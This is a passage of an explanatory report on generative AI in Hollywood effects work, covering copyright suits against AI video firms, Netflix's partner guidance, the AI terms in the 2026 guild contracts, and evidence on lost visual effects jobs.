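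Midjourney is also trying to remove the claim that it contributed to copyright infringement by its subscribers. In July it argued that a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling defeats this claim. The ruling, in a case between Cox Communications and Sony Music, limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can still argue that it infringed their copyrights directly.

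A trial is unlikely soon. The original timetable, reported by the law firm McKool Smith, set a deadline of 21 September for exchanging ordinary evidence, but the judge approved the plan for copying the training data eight days after that. The experts will need time to search five generations of image data and the video collection.

### MiniMax and ByteDance

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs a video generator called Hailuo AI, which it advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued it in September 2025. The defendants, a Chinese company and a Singaporean one that operate under the MiniMax name, asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that American courts had no authority over them and that the studios had registered their films but not the individual characters. AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax* reports a third argument, that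 the training took place in China, outside the reach of American copyright law.

Judge Blumenfeld rejected the motions in May 2026. He found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was a sufficient link to the United States. He also relied on an earlier decision that copyright in a work covers any sufficiently distinctive character in it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he also allowed the claims over training and over contributing to users' infringement to proceed. He considered MiniMax's use of the studios' characters in its advertisements enough to support a claim that it had encouraged infringement.

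The ruling lets the case go ahead. The judge had to take the studios' allegations as true at this stage, so he hasn't decided whether or where MiniMax trained on their films. His reasoning on contributory infringement may not help the studios much against Midjourney, because it depended on the advertisements.

The dispute over Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, produced quicker results. In February 2026 a realistic clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a Los Angeles rooftop spread online. Disney, Paramount and the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyrights. Disney's lawyers accused it of a "virtual smash-and-grab". ByteDance paused the model's worldwide release, PYMNTS reported in March, and added safeguards.

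By October ByteDance had a newer model, Seedance 2.5. VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI models for copyright problems, tested it along with 14 others and found that it had improved noticeably since the letters. But all 15 models produced a protected character at least once when the user hadn't asked for one by name, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026). Midjourney's version 8.1 did it most often. VN.ai sells these checks, so it has an interest in finding problems, but its result suggests that blocking character names isn't enough and that a production could accidentally get someone else's character in the background of a shot.

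The letters changed what ByteDance's model would generate, but they didn't settle whether ByteDance was entitled to train on the footage. A group of YouTube creators is testing that in court, alleging that ByteDance took millions of videos from the site to train its models. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss their case in October 2026, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A decision in the creators' favour would help the studios, but it could also affect suppliers that the studios use.

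### Do the studios do the same thing?

In its defence against the studios, Midjourney says that "many dozens" of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses and that effects vendors working for both companies use its service, according to updown.ru's *Midjourney Slams Lawsuit Filed by Disney to Prevent AI Training*. It also wants to know whether the studios train their own models on other people's work. Its lawyer, Bobby Ghajar, argued that even a private storyboarding tool trained this way would show that such copying is an industry custom, according to Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*.

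David Singer, the studios' lawyer, called the request a "fishing expedition". He told the court that the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and distributing pictures of their characters, and that any copyright owner would ask the same of any infringer, whether or not it used AI.

The court mostly agreed with the studios in June 2026. It held that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work, so the studios' own business with AI has little bearing on it. The defence of "unclean hands" requires serious misconduct by the plaintiff that is directly related to the case and has harmed the defendant. The studios must disclose when they approved generative AI for pictures intended for the public that feature the characters in the suit, and what they used to train any model for that purpose. They needn't do the same for tools for internal use. The requirement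 would cover an AI shot of Spider-Man in a film, for example, but not a model that draws storyboards.

In *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), law professor Rebecca Tushnet doubts part of the order's reasoning. The court relied on the principle that copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. She asks whether a studio training a similar model wouldn't just be a different user with the same purpose as Midjourney. Midjourney asked the district judge on 29 June to review the order.

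The studios have a good defence of the output they use, because a production that generates a football crowd or a river for its own story isn't selling anyone else's character. Midjourney could stop producing images of Darth Vader and still sell pictures of crowds and rivers.

The studios' answer on training is weaker. They say that copying films to train a model is itself infringement, yet they and their vendors use commercial models whose developers face similar accusations. 404 Media reported in 2024 that a leaked Runway spreadsheet of possible training sources included the YouTube channels of Disney, Netflix and Pixar. In July 2026 a car photography company sued Runway and others, alleging that they had used at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If the studios win on training, some of the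 tools used on their own productions could become more expensive or legally risky. Losing on training but winning on output might suit them better than winning on both, because they would keep control of their characters and could go on using the tools.

It remains unknown whether Disney, Universal or Warner Bros. has trained a private model on unlicensed work, and the June order makes it less likely that Midjourney will find out. The email addresses are fair evidence that studio employees used Midjourney, but they don't show what the employees made or whether some of them were collecting evidence for the suit.

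### Netflix's rules for its partners

Producers and vendors can't wait for the courts to settle these questions before they finish a shot. Netflix published guidance for them in August 2025. A partner has to tell Netflix about any planned use of generative AI and check it against five conditions, which TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* sets out:

- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material that the production doesn't own.
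- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be part of the finished programme.
- Nobody uses AI to replace or create performances, or work covered by a union contract, without consent.

If the partner can answer yes to all five, telling the Netflix contact may be enough. If any answer is "no" or "unsure", the partner needs to ask for guidance first. Cineuropa lists mood boards, reference images and temporary mock-ups as examples of low-risk use. The same conditions apply to vendors that combine several models in their own system.

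The first condition addresses the kind of claim the studios have brought against Midjourney. The second keeps unreleased footage out of someone else's model. The fourth avoids the question of ownership, since it hardly matters who owns a mock-up that no viewer will see. Netflix does use generated images in finished programmes, as in *El Eternauta*, but the guidance requires partners to get its approval first.

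Broadcast reports that some uses always need written approval, including putting unreleased scripts, production images or personal details of the cast and crew into a tool. Netflix also wants to approve any generated main character or setting that is central to the story, because weak copyright would harm it most there. Partners should avoid invented material that viewers could mistake for real events, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. A generated news clip in a documentary about a recent war could easily mislead people, while a generated battle from 1776 is unlikely to.

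A vendor that wants to use a model for the collapse shot can generate rough pictures of the ruined street for the director after telling Netflix. Before it loads the unreleased plate into the model, it needs written approval and a tool that won't train on the footage. It needs approval again to put the generated building in the episode, and someone should check that the building doesn't reproduce a recognisable design from another film.

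Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer quoted in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, thinks Netflix's rules can reduce its legal risk but says their effectiveness depends on whether partners comply. Netflix can't easily tell from a finished shot which models a subcontractor used, and partners can't verify every claim about training because most developers don't publish a list of the footage they used. The second condition prevents a model from learning from Netflix's material in future, but it doesn't establish that the developer had permission for the material it used before.

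## What union contracts require when AI is used on a shot

Netflix asks its partners whether they plan to use AI to replace union work without consent. Whether they need consent depends on which union, if any, represents the person whose work would change. None of the main Hollywood contracts bans generative AI from a shot. They give writers, actors, directors and crew different rights to notice, consent, pay or consultation, and they bind only the employers that have agreed to them. Most artists at effects vendors have no such contract.

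### Scripts and training data

The writers' contract has the least effect on a shot, because its AI rules mainly concern scripts. Since 2023, a studio has had to tell writers when it gives them material made with AI, and it can't require them to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. These rules don't give writers a say in how the studio creates what they describe, such as a stadium crowd.

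The 2026 contract, set out in the memorandum of agreement, WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), keeps the 2023 rules and adds one about training. A studio must give the guild written notice if it licenses writers' material to train certain AI systems. The guild can then ask for a meeting, which can cover payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay anything. Studios must also meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use and intend to use generative AI. Writers can take claims under the contract to arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker.

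The duty to give notice applies only if an outside company pays for the licence and the resulting system is commercial and open to the public. Lionsgate's plan for a private model, trained by Runway for the studio's own film-makers, would probably not have required notice. Nor would a model that Netflix trained at InterPositive, since Netflix owns that company.

It's also unclear whether the rule covers finished films. The WGA's summary for members (2026) mentions both scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the memorandum, which the summary says prevails if the two differ, mentions only "literary material". Video models learn from footage, so a studio could argue that it owes the writers no notice when it licenses a film to train one.

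Actors have a clearer version of this right, which expressly covers filmed and recorded performances. The trade report *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* says the studios made a similar promise to directors and agreed to bargain over any payment due to them. But the AMPTP refused to promise any union a share of the revenue from public AI models. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that the AMPTP argued studios hadn't yet worked out how to make a real business of such licences. Disney's agreement with OpenAI had collapsed a few months earlier.

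### Copies of real actors

A studio generally needs a performer's consent to create a digital replica, a computer-made copy of the performer's likeness or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a guide for members, explains the rules the union won in 2023. The studio must give 48 hours' notice before scanning someone, or ask at the time of hiring if that is later. The request for consent must be conspicuous and describe the intended use in reasonable detail. The studio owns the replica, but must get consent again, and usually pay again, to use it in another production.

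The guide also described some gaps. For example, if an actor had consented to a use before a strike, the studio could go ahead with it during the strike. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the 2026 contract forbids this wherever the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Studios must now also restrict access to stored replicas. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for its use, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the contract's protections in writing.

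Some of the changes respond more directly to generative video. Software can now copy an actor from the footage shot for the film without a scan, and the contract makes clear that such a copy has the same protection as a scanned one. A studio can still digitally alter a performance without asking the actor again if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract specifies that "scripted" refers to a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. Otherwise a studio could rewrite the scene after the shoot and claim that the altered performance followed the script.

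The changes also require a production that uses a replica it didn't create, such as one the actor already owned, to pay at least the minimum rate for a day's acting, plus any residuals that a live performance would have earned. For productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027, a studio will need the actor's consent before it uses a replica to dub the performance into another language.

### "Significant additional value"

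The contract has separate rules for synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy any real performer. A character counts as a "Synthetic" only if the producer hired no human for the role. The character must also be meant to look like a human performer, and must actually look like one. It can't be recognisable as a particular performer or be voiced by a person. A generated dragon is therefore not a Synthetic, and neither is a generated man who speaks with an actor's voice.

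The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they don't intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The producer must show that value compared with both a digital replica and an actor on set.

If a script calls for a man to fall from a burning tower, the producer might say that a Synthetic is safer than a stunt performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said the union would then ask why a replica of one of its members couldn't do the fall. A replica is just as safe, and the member would have to consent and be paid. He told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that the two kinds of character differ very little in what they can do, which would make the union's question hard to answer. The producer might have a better case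 for using a Synthetic if the character is artificial in the story.

It is harder to say whether lower cost counts as value. A cheaper character benefits the studio, but the contract refers to value to the "motion picture". A producer could argue that the savings paid for a better battle scene. People familiar with the deal told TheWrap that it contains no agreed definition of the phrase, so an arbitrator may be the first to decide what it means.

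A producer who wants to use a Synthetic has to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek more money in arbitration than a human would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month. That delay alone could discourage a production with a soundstage booked and actors waiting from using Synthetics.

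Many people had expected the union to demand a simpler deterrent, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood. A production would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because their companies' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. A fixed charge would have been easier to enforce, but a studio could have treated it as an ordinary expense. The test the union accepted exposes a studio to a larger and less predictable bill. According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, critics inside the union think the test's wording is too vague to be effective and that studios will test its limits.

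### The director and generated footage

The new directors' contract treats a generated shot much like one from a camera. The Directors Guild's leaflet for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), summarizes this as "footage is footage". For example, if a director films an actor and the studio generates a stadium behind him, the studio can't claim that the stadium falls outside the director's job. TheWrap reports that the studio must also disclose, during negotiations to hire a director, whether and how it will use AI on the project.

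The DGA (2026) described this as establishing the "Director's control over AI-generated footage", but that control appears to be limited. According to its leaflet, an employer may not use generative AI on the creative elements of a picture "without consulting you", and may not make a scripted stunt more difficult "unless you consent". A director can therefore veto a harder stunt, but the studio apparently only has to ask for the director's views before using AI. If the director wants 500 real extras, the studio can listen and still choose to generate them. The director then has a stronger claim to decide how the generated crowd looks and moves.

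Under a separate rule in the leaflet, directors have the right to take part in decisions about "special photography and processes" after filming, but only if they are available. A television director may have moved to another series by the time a vendor starts on the crowd, and so might have less say over it. Under the leaflet's rules, however, employers may not retaliate against directors who assert their creative rights.

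The contract renews a 2023 rule that a person must do the work of the guild's members, so a studio can't delegate an assistant director's duties to AI. Some assistant directors may still lose their jobs, because they organise the extras on set and a production with fewer extras may need fewer assistant directors. Studios will also pay for a programme to train members to use AI, which was expected to begin by the end of 2026, according to the trade report on the ratification.

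### The votes and a four-year wait

Members approved all three contracts by large margins. The WGA (2026) reported 4,282 votes in favour and 456 against, or 90.38 per cent in favour, but didn't give the turnout. Among actors, 91.4 per cent voted yes on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, according to Screen Daily (2026). Fewer than 18 per cent of eligible actors voted for the contract. The DGA (2026) announced on 26 June that its members had approved theirs "overwhelmingly" but gave no figures.

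These votes are weak evidence of whether members liked the AI terms, because members had to accept or reject each contract as a whole. The writers' deal, for instance, is projected to bring at least $321 million in additional contributions to a health fund that was in serious trouble. RedShark News concluded that writers had traded AI enforcement for that money.

The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030 and the actors' on 30 June 2030. The directors' four-year agreement should also end on 30 June 2030, since their previous contract ended on that date in 2026. Hollywood contracts usually last three years, but RedShark News reports that the AMPTP made a longer term its top priority with every union, to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. It also reports that SAG-AFTRA can't strike over AI until 2030.

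The contracts last four years, which is a long time in this technology. Netflix had acknowledged its first AI effects sequence only a year before the actors' contract took effect. The contracts allow some adjustment before 2030, through the writers' regular meetings and the actors' bargaining over individual Synthetics. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the actors' process "opens the door to continued discussion in real time on real projects". But if the discussion fails, the actors have to rely on an arbitrator, because they have given up the threat of a strike.

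### Film crews and animators

Most unionised crew, including camera operators and editors, work under the Basic Agreement, IATSE's contract with the producers (2024). Its AI terms are in a sideletter, a supplement of about two pages.

Under the IATSE contract, employers can't require an employee to write AI prompts in a way that would displace another covered employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). An editor could therefore refuse to prompt a model to do an assistant editor's job. As worded, the rule doesn't stop a manager from writing the prompt or a colleague from volunteering to write it.

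Variety reported in 2024 that crew members can ask their employer for a consultation about AI, and that a committee would set up training. Crew members who bring their own AI system to work can charge a rental fee for it, as a sound recordist might for a microphone. Employers can't outsource the use of AI to non-union labour. Anyone who loses a job to AI can claim the severance pay and retraining that the contract already provided for "technological change". These terms make it more expensive to replace a crew member and give the crew some warning, but the employer still decides whether to replace them.

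The Animation Guild, which has more than 6,000 members, won similar terms later in 2024. Its three-year contract requires studios to notify and consult members about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* reported that three members of the guild's own negotiating committee opposed the deal over its AI terms. Some on the committee thought animators could still lose their jobs to AI. The executive board stood by the contract, and a supermajority of voters approved it. Consultation lets animators argue against a tool before the studio adopts it, but doesn't let them refuse to use it.

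Artists at effects vendors, who often do similar work, usually have no right even to a consultation.

### The first contracts for effects workers

Effects workers employed directly by a few studios have begun to get union contracts. The crew of the *Avatar* films approved its contract in February 2025, and workers at Marvel and Disney approved a joint contract in May, according to The A.V. Club's *At long last, Marvel and Disney VFX workers ratify first union contract*. IATSE announced the two contracts together.

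The *Avatar* contract is with Lightstorm, James Cameron's production company. It takes its AI language from the Basic Agreement and adds protection against technological change and subcontracting, according to Gizmodo's *VFX Workers for Marvel and Disney Ratify First Union Contract*. Current workers get preference when the company hires for future *Avatar* films. This may matter as much as the AI terms, because effects crews usually have to find new work after each film.

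The A.V. Club found that IATSE's summary of the Marvel and Disney contract doesn't mention AI. The full contract may include AI terms, but IATSE would probably have advertised them, as it did for *Avatar*. Workers can enforce the pay, overtime and rest rules through a grievance and arbitration procedure.

Seventeen visual effects workers at Apple Studios began organising in June 2024. After the company declined to recognise their union voluntarily, they voted 12 to 0 in an official election that August to join IATSE. Lang (2026), in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*, reported in October 2026 that they had secured a contract, more than two years after they began organising. The contract includes the Basic Agreement's AI protections and ties annual pay rises to those in that agreement.

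In July 2026 the American on-set effects crew from several *Star Wars* productions, including *The Mandalorian and Grogu*, also joined IATSE. Negotiations hadn't begun when Ray (2026) reported this in *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*, so the crew had no contract and no AI terms.

These groups consist mainly of client-side VFX crew. Apple's group, for example, includes supervisors, coordinators, data wranglers and some production artists. The *Avatar* group also has technical staff who work on creatures and characters. Each group's members share an employer. The 2025 contracts cover only people whom Marvel, Disney or Lightstorm employs directly, according to Laughing Place's *VFX Workers from Disney, Marvel, and "Avatar" Ratify First Union Contracts*, a fan site's summary of Variety's reporting.

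Few effects workers are known to have AI terms in a union contract. A member of the *Avatar* negotiating team said in IATSE's announcement that "over ninety people" stood behind the team. Apple's 17 bring the total to a little over 100. The announcement doesn't count unionised artists at vendors in the United States or Canada, and IATSE doesn't organise in Britain. The contracts at Marvel, Disney, Lightstorm and Apple add no vendor artists, because all four employers are production companies. Artists at a vendor owned by a studio, such as Netflix's Eyeline, wouldn't automatically come under a union contract either. They would have to organise and negotiate one, as Apple's crew did.

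### A stadium crowd around one actor

Suppose an American series films its star among 200 extras in a small block of seats at a Los Angeles stadium. A vendor then uses a video model to fill another 40,000 seats. Without AI, the production would have hired 500 extras and filmed them in one block after another.

The contract restricts copying or altering a performance, so the star has little to object to if the studio only adds a new background. But if the studio later makes him turn and wave to the generated crowd, it needs his consent if he didn't wave during filming and the script he had received didn't include it.

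The extras' rights depend on how the vendor makes the spectators. If it copies the 200 people into other seats as digital replicas, they have the right to be notified and asked for consent, even if the vendor works from the day's footage and never scans them. The studio would have to ask them again before using their replicas in a different series.

If the model invents 40,000 people who resemble nobody real, the extras have no likeness to protect. SAG-AFTRA could argue instead that the spectators are Synthetics, because they look human, copy no identifiable performer and have no human voice. The argument is weakest on whether one face in a distant stand counts as a "role". Even if it does, the studio can reply that nobody would have hired 40,000 extras, so humans would not otherwise have played these parts. Netflix says such shots in *Brasil 70* would have been cut without AI, which would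 support that defence.

The union would have a stronger case over the 300 extras the production would have hired without AI, since the studio could have filled the seats with people or paid replicas. The studio would have to argue that the generated versions bring "significant additional value", or that background figures don't count as Synthetics. The contract summary doesn't settle either point, and the union may decide that one scene involves too little money to fight over. It would be more likely to challenge a studio that did this in every episode.

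The director should have learned of the plan to use AI when negotiating the job, and the studio must consult the director before using it on the shot. The AI-generated crowd is then part of the footage the director directs, so the director can ask for another version if the model makes everyone stand up at the wrong moment. But the director can't insist that the studio hire the 300 extras the crowd replaces.

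A data wrangler records lens settings, camera positions and other details on set for the vendor. Under the union contract on an Apple production, a data wrangler could ask for a consultation about AI and refuse to write prompts that would displace a colleague. The *Avatar* contract uses the same AI language. Marvel's data wranglers also have a union contract, but it may not include these rights. Those on a *Star Wars* series are still waiting for a contract, and many on other productions have no union.

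The rule on prompts might not help the compositor even on an Apple production, because it protects covered employees and a compositor at an outside vendor isn't one. The rule would apparently let Apple ask its data wrangler to write prompts that eliminate half the compositor's work. The ban on outsourcing AI work to non-union labour probably wouldn't apply either, because studios were sending compositing to vendors before they used AI.

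Compositors, whose daily work the model changes most, can claim nothing under any of these contracts unless their vendor has one of its own. The vendor may choose to retrain its artists or share the savings with them, but American film unions can't force it to.

### Productions in other countries

Netflix's best-known AI effects come from Argentina, Brazil and India, where these contracts probably protect few of the people involved. The actors' contract can cover performers working outside the United States, and its 2026 changes include rules on their holidays and housing. An American star hired under that contract for a film in Brazil would keep its protections against unauthorised replicas. Extras hired locally by a Brazilian company would normally have to rely on Brazilian law and any agreement with a local union.

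IATSE's members work in the United States and Canada, and the *Star Wars* group includes only U.S. workers. Directors wanted their union to cover members who work overseas but won only a promise of further meetings, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The AMPTP will also remind producers not to discriminate against guild members when hiring for overseas productions.

A studio could therefore try AI crowds abroad without consulting a guild director or justifying them to SAG-AFTRA. Nothing in Netflix's accounts suggests it chose its locations for this reason. Its executives emphasised small budgets, and Netflix was making local-language series in all three countries anyway. Moving a production abroad matters less to compositors, who would probably have no union contract in Los Angeles either.

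### The Basic Agreement expires in 2027

IATSE will be the next large union to negotiate. Its *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) lists three annual pay rises, the last of which took effect on 1 August 2026. The contract ends with its third year, on 31 July 2027. The Animation Guild's three-year contract is also up for renewal in 2027.

IATSE could copy some terms from the 2026 agreements. It could ask for notice when studios license members' work for AI training, or for damages that exceed lost wages, which the actors have for Synthetics. It could also try to turn the crew's right to be consulted into a right to refuse. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), an article for employers, Jackson Lewis expects unions to keep pressing for pay when AI uses their members' work and for protection of members' current jobs.

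IATSE can threaten to strike once its contract expires, but the actors, writers and directors will all be under contract until 2030. A crew strike would stop most filming in Hollywood but would disrupt effects work less, because non-union vendors could continue with footage already shot. The AMPTP will probably again ask for a four-year contract, which would fix the crew's AI terms until the middle of 2031.

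Effects workers may not all get the new AI terms at once. *Disney, Marvel, and 'Avatar' VFX Workers Finally Ratify First Union Contracts*, on the fan site Pirates and Princesses, reports that the Marvel and Disney contract runs for four years, which would take it to about 2029. The *Star Wars* crew might get the terms sooner. Workers at Marvel, Disney and Apple each took about two years to get from a vote to a contract. At that pace, the *Star Wars* crew would reach a contract in 2028 and could ask for whatever AI terms IATSE had won in 2027.

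## What has happened to visual effects jobs

American film and video production employed about a third fewer people in early 2026 than at its peak in late 2022. Most of those jobs disappeared before the major studios put much generative video on screen. The end of the streaming boom, the 2023 strikes and competition from other countries explain the early losses far better than AI does. Job losses among effects artists are harder to measure because official statistics seldom count them separately.

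### Two figures for Los Angeles

Hannan writes that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs nationwide fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026.

The county figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *L.A.'s Entertainment Economy Is Looking Like a Disaster Movie*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that the bureau counted 142,000 people in the county's motion picture industry at the end of 2022 and about 100,000 two years later, a fall of 30 per cent. The Washington Times (2026) calls the category "motion picture and sound recording", which includes cinemas and music studios as well as film crews and effects vendors.

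The 35 per cent is close to the fall in the national series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), where production jobs drop 36 per cent, from 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026. But October 2022 was the highest month of the decade, and the February figure is preliminary and 15,000 below January's. Measured from February 2016, the fall is 21 per cent. The series also leaves out most effects vendors, because American industry codes put specialist post-production companies in a separate category.

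The monthly figures are still useful for dating the losses:

| Month | US production jobs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Before either strike |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Highest month after the strikes |
| February 2025 | 197,300 | First season of *House of David* premieres |
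| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

More than 55,000 jobs disappeared in the three months to January 2023, when no video model was good enough for effects work. By February 2025, 88 per cent of the total fall had happened. If AI had caused every loss after that, it would account for the remaining 12 per cent. Its share could be larger if it also held back a recovery.

Job losses in Los Angeles County seem to have slowed as studios used more AI. The county lost an average of 21,000 jobs a year in 2023 and 2024, but 6,700 in the year to May 2026, according to People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood*. The article still links the losses to AI, citing a claim about animation costs from BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) also links job losses to AI, based on their timing. It reports that the US has lost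 more than 200,000 creative jobs since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that total includes publishing and broadcasting, and the fall in film production began before then.

### London, Montreal and Vancouver

The *Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas* counts effects workers directly, though it combines them with animators. Its 2025 edition covers 120,000 people at 2,450 studios. The trade publication IBC reports that the global workforce grew 9.3 per cent in the second half of 2024 and shrank 7.6 per cent in the first half of 2025, for a net gain of 1 per cent over the year. London's workforce fell 5.1 per cent to 10,564, behind Los Angeles (12,354) and Mumbai (10,866).

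London's visual effects workforce fell by about 570 people. Technicolor, which owned the vendors MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025, and Jellyfish Pictures closed a month later. IBC estimates that these closures eliminated around 500 British jobs, so they could explain most of London's loss. Technicolor failed two months before Netflix released *El Eternauta*, too early for the group to have lost many orders to AI.

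Quebec, whose industry is mostly in Montreal, lost far more. It had over 8,000 effects and animation workers in late 2022, according to Cartoon Brew's *Quebec's Animation And VFX Industries Are Collapsing*. KPMG's figures for the province's film and television council, BCTQ, show 4,663 workers in December 2023 and 2,244 in September 2025. In February 2026, the vendor Digital Domain announced the closure of its Quebec studio, eliminating about 100 more jobs.

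By these figures, nearly 60 per cent of the loss since 2022 came before the province announced its cap on tax credits in March 2024, though BCTQ, which wants a more generous credit, blames the cap. The split is approximate because the estimates don't all use the same method. Global News gave 3,100 workers for mid-2024, while Cartoon Brew's figures from about the same time imply nearly 4,000. IATSE's *Quebec's VFX & Animation Industry Already Experiencing Negative Effects* also blames the cap for "devastating job losses", but says the industry had been struggling since the strikes.

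The evidence for Vancouver is mostly a list of closures. Framestore shut its office there in July 2024, and AWN's *Framestore to Close Vancouver Facility* reports that an internal email attributed the decision to the fall in production after the actors' strike. MPC also closed its Vancouver office. British Columbia raised its tax credits to as much as 40 per cent in early 2025, according to *VFX artists sound the alarm* (Seale, 2026) in the Canadian business publication The Logic. BCTQ now ranks Vancouver fourth among the world's effects and animation centres and Quebec seventh, so Vancouver may have picked up some of Montreal's work.

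### Fewer productions, in different places

During the pandemic, streaming companies competed to build up their libraries, and effects-heavy shows suited them because artists could work from home. Netflix alone used 90 Canadian effects vendors between 2021 and 2024, Seale reports. When subscriptions didn't cover the cost, the companies cut their budgets. The number of scripted projects shot in Los Angeles fell from 228 in 2022 to 183 in 2023 and 157 in 2024, according to figures from the permit office FilmLA in TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*.

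The strikes came in the middle of this decline. Otis College (2023), a Los Angeles art school that studies creative employment, found that entertainment jobs in Greater Los Angeles fell by 17 per cent during the strikes. Effects vendors felt the stoppage later than film crews because they could work for months on footage that had already been shot, but there was no new footage when that ran out.

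Some of the remaining production moved abroad. The number of television projects shot in Los Angeles fell from 105 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, while the number shot in Britain rose from 22 to 39. The Milken Institute's *Hollywood Reset* attributes 17,234 lost jobs in California to the state's shrinking share of American entertainment between 2019 and 2023. Filming in Los Angeles has since risen modestly. *Mayor Bass Lauds Film and TV Production Uptick*, from the Los Angeles Mayor's Office, reports 10.7 per cent more filming days in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, and 147 projects with tax credits under the latest version of the state's programme.

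The effect of studio mergers on jobs is harder to assess. Merged companies often cut duplicate staff and release fewer films, which leaves visual effects vendors with fewer customers. But Paramount and Warner Bros. came under the same owner after most of the fall in employment had already happened.

### Eyeline in Hyderabad

Netflix's effects company added jobs in India while it was learning to use generative AI. Scanline, now part of Eyeline, opened in Mumbai in 2022 and added a production hub in Hyderabad in March 2025, a month before the release of *El Eternauta*. Jeff Shapiro, Eyeline's chief executive, told TheWrap later that year that the company was hiring in India and Korea. He also said Netflix hadn't been prepared for how much work its productions would send Scanline after it bought the company.

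TheWrap doesn't say how many people work in Hyderabad or whether Eyeline cut jobs elsewhere to pay for them, so this doesn't prove that particular jobs moved. But if Eyeline sent work to a cheaper office and stopped replacing compositors who left its Los Angeles office, outsiders could easily blame the AI tools it was advertising.

Global employment figures also fit relocation better than mass replacement. The world's effects and animation workforce was roughly stable in the year to mid-2025, although London's shrank. AI could eventually weaken India's position, because low wages matter less if software does most of the rotoscoping.

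### What the labour studies found

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure AI's share of the losses. California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025, and employment in film, television and sound fell by 29.6 per cent. The researchers used shift-share analysis, which divides the change in an industry's jobs into three parts:

change = J·n + J·(i − n) + J·(c − i)

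J is the number of jobs the industry has in California at the start, n is the growth rate of total American employment, i is the industry's national growth rate, and c is its growth rate in California. Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs in California and shrinks by 20 per cent there and 12 per cent nationally, while total American employment grows by 3 per cent. The national part is a gain of 3,000 jobs, the industry part is a loss of 15,000, and the Californian part is a loss of 8,000.

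Otis College attributed half of the 114,000 losses to industry trends and half to conditions in California, such as high costs. This split is rough, because the largest loss it attributes to California in any sector is 4,500 jobs, so its nine sectors could total at most 40,500, not 57,000. The method also can't separate AI from other industry trends. If studios everywhere replaced artists with software, those losses would be part of the 15,000 in the example.

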